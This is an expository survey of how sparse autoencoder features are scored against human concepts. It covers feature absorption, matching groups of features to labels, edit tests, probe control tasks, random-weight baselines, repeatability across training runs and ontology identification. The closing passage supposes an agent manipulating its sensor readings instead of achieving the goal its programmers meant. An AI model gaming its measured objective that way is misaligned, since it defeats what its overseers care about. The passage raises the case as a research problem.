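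Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on two other language models. The rate was higher in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The exact rates are somewhat arbitrary, because the test's thresholds come from inspecting examples. They are probably also too low, because the test misses cases where several features share the absorbed letter, or where the main feature weakens without switching off.

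### Lawful variants and arbitrary exceptions

The two features for L are like allophones. A simple rule about position predicts which p sound occurs in "pin" and "spin", and a rule about capital letters predicts which L feature is active. In both cases, someone can group the variants and explain in a sentence why they belong together. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits a serious problem, because the features are easy to identify and some purposes require the finer distinction.

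No rule about spelling or meaning explains why the S feature doesn't activate on "short". The feature can be described as active on every S word except those where another feature has absorbed the letter, but those exceptions still have to be found, and they depend on the size and sparsity of the autoencoder. Irregular verbs are a closer parallel than allophones. "Went" already contains the past tense, so English speakers don't add "-ed" to it, and learners have to memorise the exception.

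F1 doesn't distinguish the two situations. Suppose a text has 100 tokens that start with L, 70 of them lowercase, and one feature is active on exactly those 70 while another is active on exactly the other 30. The lowercase feature alone has an F1 of 0.82, and the two together have an F1 of 1. Now suppose the text also has 100 tokens that start with S, ten of which are "short", and the S feature is active on exactly the other 90. Its F1 is 0.95, and adding the feature for "short" raises this to 1. Absorption lowers F1 less in this example, but every further exception would need another feature, and a researcher who stopped at 0.95 might never learn which words were missing. This matters most for features meant to detect something like deception, where a few unnoticed gaps could make the detector useless.

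### Choosing a group of features

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for matching a small group of features to a concept. The study used two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and two collections of labelled photographs. CUB has pictures of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern. COCO has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

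Their algorithm is called fully-binary matching pursuit. It treats a feature as on if its activation is above zero, and builds the group one feature at a time:

1. Find the feature that best matches the images still to be covered, which at the start are all the images with the attribute.
2. Add it to the group. The group counts as on whenever at least one of its members is on, which is a logical OR.
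3. If this doesn't raise the group's F1 for the whole attribute, drop the new feature and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the images on which the new feature is on from those still to be covered, and go back to the first step.

The algorithm also stops when the group reaches a maximum size, normally three. For the first step, the researchers recommend F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall:

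F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A feature in a group can miss some images of the concept, because other features in the group may cover them. But if it is on for images without the concept, the whole group will be too.

Here is an invented example with 16 images, of which images 1 to 8 show a bird with a striped breast. The last three columns give each feature's F0.5 for the images still to be covered in that round:

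| Feature | Images on which it is on | Round 1 (1–8) | Round 2 (5–8) | Round 3 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| B | 1–4 | **0.83** | in group | in group |
| C | 5–7 | 0.75 | **0.94** | in group |
| D | 8, 13, 14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | **0.38** |

The algorithm first picks B, which has an F1 of 0.67 for the whole attribute. In round 2 it adds C, and the pair covers seven of the eight striped birds with no mistakes, for an F1 of 0.93. Only image 8 is left. Feature D matches it best, but D is also on for two birds without stripes. Adding D would lower the group's F1 to 0.89, so the algorithm leaves it out and stops with B and C.

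Matching a single feature by F1 would have selected A, with a score of 0.80. Taking the three features with the highest individual F1 scores, A, B and C, would still have scored 0.80, because A is already on wherever B or C is. The same thing happens with real features. For one type of autoencoder with 256 features, trained on COCO, a group of the ten best individual matches had an adjusted score of 0.08, compared with 0.34 for the algorithm's groups.

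These scores are adjusted for chance matches, which are more likely in a larger dictionary. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained autoencoder with random weights scored higher as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. They therefore match an untrained autoencoder of the same size to the concepts in the same way, and subtract its score from the trained one's. If a small dictionary scored 0.40 and its untrained counterpart 0.10, while a large one scored 0.45 and its counterpart 0.20, the adjusted score would be 0.30 for the small dictionary and 0.25 for the large one.

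Groups of features matched the labels better than single features in all four types of autoencoder, on both collections. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder hasn't properly learned an attribute that takes so many features. Even the best groups fell well short of supervised probes on the bird attributes, which means that small groups of features left out much of the information in the activations.

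Some mismatches came from the labels. Features matched to "orange upperparts" also activated for birds with orange underparts, so they seem to represent the colour without its location. Some images that activated the group for "striped breast" showed stripes that the annotators had not labelled.

### Changing one attribute in an image

A feature can match a label without representing the attribute. Klotz and colleagues found one that matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. To test for this, they used an AI image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. They edited birds, for example by adding spots to a plain breast, and removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from everyday scenes. After checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. People reviewed every scene pair,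 but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the unflagged bird pairs, so the set still contains some faulty edits.

The TAPAScore (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score) measures whether the groups respond correctly to the edits. For each pair, the change is +1 if a group switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The score is the average change for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one:

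TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Suppose 100 edits turn a plain breast into a striped one. If the group for "striped" switches on in 40 of them and off in 5, Δadd is 0.35. If the group for "plain" switches off in 30 and on in 10, Δrem is −0.20, and the score is 0.55 out of 2. For the scenes, where the edits only remove objects, Δadd is 0 and the maximum score is 1.

The main finding is that a larger dictionary can match the labels better while responding less well to the edits. These are the results for groups of features from CLIP:

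| Images | Type of autoencoder | Match with labels as the dictionary grows | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | TopK | Rises up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Birds | BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match |
| Birds | Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match |
| Birds | JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable |
| Scenes | TopK and BatchTopK | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then falls at larger sizes |
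| Scenes | Matryoshka | Rises | Rises up to 2,048, then levels off |
| Scenes | JumpReLU | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps the 32 strongest features for each image, BatchTopK keeps an average of 32 per image over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

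The decline was milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and it did not always occur: the Matryoshka autoencoder's response to bird edits improved with size. Across types and sizes of autoencoder, a better match with the bird labels went with a better response to the edits, but for groups of features on the scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero.

Klotz and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of interpretability and recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The decline is likely due in part to large dictionaries having more features for typical surroundings, like the tennis feature, which match the labels well but don't change when the object disappears. Another possibility is that the groups are too small. If a large dictionary splits "umbrella" among ten features, a group of three will miss some of the changes in the other seven. The dictionary would then still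 represent the concept, but the concept would be harder to find. Repeating the edit test with larger groups would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also checked whether groups for other attributes changed when they shouldn't have. On average, 12% of these groups switched on or off after an edit to a scene, and 21% after an edit to a bird. One in five is a lot for an edit meant to change a single attribute, though the researchers consider these rates low. Faulty edits and shared features may both be partly responsible. For example, a feature for yellow can belong to the groups for both "yellow head" and "yellow throat".

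The edit test is stronger evidence than a match with labels because it rules out many coincidences in the photographs. But the researchers change only the picture, so the test shows only that features respond to an attribute. To find out whether the network uses those features, they would have to change the features themselves, as Templeton and colleagues did.

### Which scores pass a basic check?

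An interpretability score should be higher for a trained autoencoder than for an untrained one or for random activations. Klotz and colleagues used CLIP to run this test on their two scores and three others. Both of their scores dropped clearly for the untrained autoencoder and random activations, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

The other three were less reliable. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, hardly distinguished the trained autoencoders from the other two conditions. A feature monosemanticity score, based on predicting attributes from features, had the same problem on the birds but not on the scenes. The third, CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the original activations remain close in the features, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The two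 monosemanticity scores were designed for single features, not for averages over a whole dictionary, so this comparison is not an entirely fair test of them.

### Letting any active feature supply the answer

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two speech networks, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active per frame. They aligned 1,000 recordings of English with their phonemes and labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames on which the feature was active. They then tested the labels on 1,000 recordings, counting a frame as correct if any active feature had the right label. In the last layer, accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

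These figures are much less impressive than they would be for a system that had to choose one phoneme per frame. Suppose 50 features are active, and each has a label drawn at random and independently from 40 equally likely phonemes. The chance that at least one label is right is

1 − (39/40)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.72

Labels unrelated to the sounds would then score 72%. The rule also doesn't penalize wrong labels. If one active feature is labelled /a/ and several others are labelled /i/, /s/ and /m/, the frame counts as correct whichever of those four phonemes it contains.

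The 72% shows how lenient the rule is, but it isn't the study's chance level. Many of the 50 active features may have no label, because a feature that responds to several phonemes usually won't pass the majority rule. With only ten random labels, the chance would be 22%. Features that are active together also tend to respond to the same sound, so their labels are not independent. Some phonemes are much more common than others, so their labels are more likely to be right by chance. A better baseline would shuffle the labels among the features and score the same frames again.

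Counting a frame as correct when any active feature has the right label raises accuracy even when the labels are informative. Under the majority rule, a feature needs to be right on only just over half of its frames. If four such features were active and their errors were independent, at least one would be right about 94% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a high score could still come from features that each predict the phoneme poorly. Reporting how many different labels are active in each frame, or making the features vote, would show how much of the accuracy remains without the benefit of several guesses.

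Aparin and colleagues also tested how widely a sound is spread across features, using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked HuBERT's features by how well they distinguished the spoken letter "A" from the other vowels. Then they removed features in that order, retraining a classifier after each removal. The classifier recognised "A" until they had removed about 1,152 features, or 19% of the total. It recognised the other vowels well until they had removed more than 27%, so the features for different vowels were at least partly separate.

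The tests show that HuBERT's information about vowels is highly redundant. In a reverse test, one or two of the top features were enough to recognise a vowel accurately, though hundreds or more carry some trace of it. The count of 1,152 for "A" therefore does not mean that HuBERT needs that many features to represent the vowel. The count also depends on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which discourages a classifier from relying on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough to erase a vowel. The researchers prefer the version without regularisation because it can use any information that remains, but they acknowledge that having more features than training examples made it unstable.

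In a separate experiment, the researchers noticed that many features were active mostly on one vowel but not on every instance of it. Either splitting or absorption could cause this pattern. The accuracy score doesn't show which, because the any-match rule accepts both.

### Do the features form a hierarchy?

An ontology includes both categories and the relations between them. A network could have a feature for every kind of bird and still not organise them under "bird". Absorption can hide these relations. If the S feature is never active on "short", looking at which features are active together would not reveal that "short" is a kind of S word.

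Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a good hierarchy should look like. Each feature should be interpretable on its own, and pairs of general and specific features (parents and children) should meet six further requirements:

| Requirement | Example with "tennis" as the parent |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | "Tennis racket" covers a more specific range of images than "tennis" |
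| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are on for similar images |
| Implication | "Tennis" is on whenever "tennis racket" is |
| Dominance | When both are on, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
| Refinement | When "tennis" is on, at least one of its children often is too |
| Correlation | "Tennis" tends to be stronger when its strongest child is stronger |

They trained six types of autoencoder on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. One type has a hierarchy built in. For the others, they linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was on in at least 90% of the cases where the child was on, giving more weight to cases where the child was strong. They then removed very small groups and features with too many children.

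For CLIP, the graph from an ordinary TopK autoencoder contained about a third of the autoencoder's 6,144 features. Child features were generally more specific than their parents and resembled one another. But how strongly a parent activated often didn't fit how strongly its children did, and when a parent was on, its children were often off. Most types of autoencoder produced graphs with little more than two levels, except for a Matryoshka autoencoder that learns to rebuild the activations at several levels of sparsity. Its graph had about 3,340 features, about 1,150 of them on the third level or deeper.

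Some of these hierarchies make sense to people. One feature for birds had children for different species, including one for chickens, which was divided into roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also had a child for angels, presumably because of their wings. Another parent combined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which have little in common except the English word "pool". CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so its features can group objects that share an ambiguous word instead of objects that a person would group together.

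Some of the Matryoshka graph's greater depth may come from near-duplicate features. For about 1,700 of its features, more than half of the images that activated either the feature or a sibling activated both. Grandien and colleagues found that this happened mainly at the lower levels, where it becomes hard to tell a true subdivision from a near duplicate.

The autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy had 361 parent features with 16 children each. Parents and their children were consistently active together, but the children were usually less specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no obvious connection with either.

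Grandien and colleagues also identified a milder form of absorption, which they call soft absorption, where the parent stays on but weakens as the child strengthens. All types of autoencoder had a substantial number of groups with this pattern, including the Matryoshka types, which are better at avoiding ordinary absorption. A test that treats features only as on or off would miss soft absorption.

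Two of their methods need some caution. The 90% rule for drawing links guarantees that the parent is nearly always on when the child is, so any pair with severe absorption is missing from the graph, and the results describe only the remaining relations. They also judge how specific a feature is by the monosemanticity score, which did not distinguish trained from untrained autoencoders in the study by Klotz and colleagues. But an average over all features can be uninformative even if the score ranks pairs correctly. When Grandien and colleagues applied the score to categories from ImageNet, a large image collection with a known hierarchy, the child scored as more specific in 94% of pairs. That supports using it to compare parents with children, at least for categories as clean as those in ImageNet.

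### Training features to fit an ontology

Researchers can train an autoencoder to give each concept its own feature, instead of searching for matching features afterwards. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first trains an autoencoder without labels, then continues training it on labelled examples, with one feature, or slot, reserved for each concept in a chosen ontology. Extra terms in the training objective push the right slot to be the most active, discourage the other features from carrying the same information, and require the slots to help predict the answer to a question. Thousands of other features remain free to represent everything else.

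The test used GPT-2 and questions about 1,000 invented people. The ontology had six relations, including birth city, employer and university. An ordinary autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features. In the aligned autoencoder on layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of questions with new wording. Choosing a slot at random would be correct 17% of the time.

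The slots also affected the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "university" slot during a question about someone's birth date, GPT-2 answered with that person's university. On layer 6, such swaps produced the exact expected answer about 85% of the time at the best strength, although the paper's abstract gives 94.8%. Most of the wrong answers were still the right kind of answer, such as a different university. The method also worked on questions that combined two of 20 relations, such as asking for the classmate of someone's mentor.

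This avoids the problem of choosing groups, but it changes what a good score means. Yang and colleagues say that their training produces the one-to-one mapping, and that the mapping may not reflect how the model organises the information. Without the training term that assigns concepts to slots, accuracy fell to chance. Like a successful probe, the slots show that the information is recoverable from the activations, and the swaps show that changing it can redirect the answer. They cannot show that GPT-2 had already organised the information into those six relations, since a different list might have fitted just as well. The method also needs the list in advance, so it cannot discover concepts that are not on it.

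## Would random features, or a second training run, score as well?

Random guessing is the simplest baseline for a score. In the AlignSAE experiment, it would have picked the right slot 17% of the time. This baseline is often too easy to beat, because a flexible classifier can learn almost any set of labels, and a search through tens of thousands of features will usually find one that fits a given concept fairly well. A stricter baseline keeps the same classifier or search but randomizes the labels, the network or the features. Researchers can also retrain an autoencoder from a different random start and check whether the same features appear again.

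### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe finds grammatical information in a network's activations or simply learns the task from its training labels. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they made a control task with the same 45 tags, in which they drew a random tag for each word and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always have tag 17, and "run" tag 4. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

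selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

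A probe can memorise a word's random tag only if the activations identify the word, so accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks because of this weakness. Its own probing method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite.

Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them around a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help it solve the task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position.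 The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they must have used more than position.

### Random networks and invented data

Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so researchers have to randomise something other than labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as those for trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which word it received, so features for particular words can still form. However, the two scores that Klotz and colleagues recommend were clearly lower for an untrained autoencoder.

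Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

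When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can explain much of the data while missing most of the concepts in it. Rare phonemes that never get a unit of their own are a similar case.

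The true features in this test occurred independently, unlike those in language. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random. They trained three baselines that restrict either the decoder, which holds the features' directions, or the encoder, which determines when each feature is on:

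- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They scored interpretability with the detection test, using 100 excerpts per feature. For sparse probing, they chose the single feature that best separated examples of a concept from other examples, such as positive reviews from negative ones, and trained a classifier on it. Guessing would score 0.50 on both tests. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

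On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best baselines nearly matched the trained autoencoder. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, no single baseline achieved all three results. The Soft-Frozen Decoder was best on interpretability and editing, and the Frozen Decoder on probing. These are the figures for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active features:

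| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All three baselines still learn from the data. With either kind of frozen decoder, the encoder still learns, and it determines when a feature is on, which is what interpretability and sparse probing depend on. The Frozen Decoder therefore shows that a feature can track a concept even if its direction is arbitrary, but not that a random feature would track the concept equally well. Even its directions were not completely arbitrary, because they came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, the probing score was 0.67.

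The Soft-Frozen Decoder can easily learn directions that partly match true features. An exact match is ruled out, since Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to reach a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With uniformly drawn directions that could not move at all, it was 0.56. The good editing result thus seems to depend partly on what the decoder learned.

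The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for matching features with human concepts, because the match depends on when features are on. Its probing score of 0.64 is 0.14 above chance, while the trained autoencoder's score is 0.22 above chance. Random activation patterns therefore account for roughly three fifths of the apparent success, probably because a search through 73,728 features finds a few that happen to fit. The gap was much larger on interpretability, where only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7.

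The results also varied between layers and models. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU scored 0.81 on probing and its best baseline scored 0.74, but all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. In 30 comparisons with frozen versions, the trained autoencoder was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

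Another objection is that features may represent concepts in groups. Korznikov and colleagues respond that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, and that these uses would be undermined if meaning belonged to groups. They also tested probes that used five features, and the best baselines still came within 3–8% of the trained autoencoders. They present their results as a criticism of current scores, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design. This seems right, provided that researchers compare each score with the baseline that randomises the part that score depends on.

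### Training the same autoencoder twice

When the HuBERT researchers repeated k-means ten times, PNMI hardly changed, but a score can stay the same while the features behind it change. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this directly by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

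Two dictionaries were compared by pairing their features one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Random directions in such large spaces almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so even 30% is far above chance. But across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the other eight.

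Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear again in another run. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words.

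In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. More training lowered the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% with ten billion tokens of data.

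The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Similarly, any point on a flat map can be described with axes pointing north and east or with axes pointing northeast and southeast, although the two pairs have no axis in common. In an artificial example, the researchers placed 20 of 100 true features in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run occupied much the same subspace as those from another. However, by the researchers'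 measure of effective dimension, this subspace took up about 60% of the full space, so it constrains the features much less than a plane would.

Repeatability was also better than automated interpretability at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across training runs, although descriptions of the features could still score highly.

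The amount of training data affects repeatability more than it affects most other scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the smallest amounts of data. But for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Two of the paper's three example matches have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less.

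The definition of sharing differs between these studies:

| Model and autoencoder | Runs compared | When a feature counts as shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, TopK, about 33,000 features | Two random starts | Same one-to-one partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | Two random starts | Same as above | 30% |
| GPT-2, TopK, about 16,000 features | 96 random starts | Decoder match of at least 0.7 in 95% of other runs | 52% |
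| GPT-2, ReLU, about 16,000 features | Several random starts | Same as above | 76–81% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 50 million and 500 million tokens | Same one-to-one partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 50 million and 500 million tokens | Same as above | 47% |

All three studies found ReLU, the older design, more repeatable than TopK or BatchTopK. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, ReLU explained less of the variance than TopK with a similar number of active features, so the most repeatable autoencoder can give a poorer reconstruction.

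### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, ask whether there is one correct set of features to find. They define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no member divides into smaller parts. ("Unit" here means any basic component, not a speech code.)

One test of completeness inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so they must have added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while a dictionary with 768 features had nothing similar.

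To test whether features can be split into smaller ones, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke the feature for "Einstein" into parts related to science, Germany, fame and words beginning with E. When a language model saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a feature like "Einstein" may include something its parts don't capture.

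Training for sparsity can produce such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

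### Can a changing dictionary match human concepts?

A dictionary can contain good matches for human concepts without being unique. Linguists can write several acceptable phoneme inventories for one language, and "Einstein" is a useful concept whether or not it has parts. For a particular concept, it matters only whether a matching feature, or a small group of features, appears in every run. The stable features show that this is possible for a substantial part of the dictionary. Even where single features change between runs, a group that covers the same subspace might still match the concept.

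A match found in only one training run may be a product of the random initialization. Searching a large dictionary makes this more likely, and a convincing description of the feature doesn't rule it out. A missing feature is also hard to interpret, because if one dictionary has no feature for deception, another trained on the same activations might have one. Researchers can address both problems by searching for the concept in several independently trained dictionaries and reporting how much its score varies.

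Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct dictionary may exist. They assume that a model represents each text as a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, and that the features can be recovered from the sum. They also assume that the texts include every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, they prove that any other dictionary that describes all the texts exactly must either be larger or use more features per text. A smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some texts.

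Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, so a second theorem covers incomplete ones. It guarantees that a dictionary of size m, if its error is close to the lowest possible, will include feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts that contain the feature, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. The intuition is that a single word for "tree beside a pavement" saves effort until someone has to describe a tree on its own. The guarantee is weak, because T(m) is at least 1 if an average text contains even one feature from the rare group, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing unless C is small. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that autoencoders recovered many more features in simulations. The theory fits the finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders recover the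 common features first. It doesn't explain why three of their four designs failed when all features were equally common, beyond the fact that those designs had not come close to the lowest possible error.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

- **Features should persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match of at least 0.7 in each of five larger ones.
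- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't seek sparsity, the share was usually zero and never above 15%.
- **Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** Features for letters, places and species generally matched their categories best in the two largest dictionaries, at every level of the hierarchy.

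The last result seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger dictionaries. In one embedding model, the feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, but it recovered at the largest sizes. The largest dictionaries also had more features active at once. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed the same number of active features, so too strict a limit on that number may be the main cause of splitting.

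These results are evidence against the view that every dictionary is arbitrary, but they don't establish that a unique set of atoms exists. Common patterns in text could produce stable features even if the rest of the dictionary had no correct form. Repeating the tests on the internal layers of a language model, and on a model with random weights, would be a stricter check.

Even a unique dictionary might not match human concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest that it would, because people also describe the world with a few concepts at a time and many languages have words for the same basic things, such as rivers and knees. As partial support, they found that about 11,000 of the 131,000 features in the largest dictionary for one embedding model had a counterpart in the other model's dictionary, with a correlation of at least 0.7. These included features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs.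 But that is only about 8% of the dictionary, and both models learned from text that people wrote. The shared features may therefore come from categories already in human language rather than from a general pressure towards the same concepts.

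## What do these scores tell us about finding human concepts inside an AI system?

People set goals and ask questions in human categories, but an AI system calculates with whatever representations its training produced. Ontology identification is the problem of matching the two. Finding a feature that matches a phoneme or a bird's markings is a small success at this. In the larger problem, the system's model may change over time, and people may not know the right answers needed to check a match.

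### Goals written for an old model of the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early statement of the problem. Suppose an artificial agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear at all, so the goal may no longer refer to anything. The programmers could instead define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, but they care about the region itself, and an agent might find it easier to manipulate the readings.

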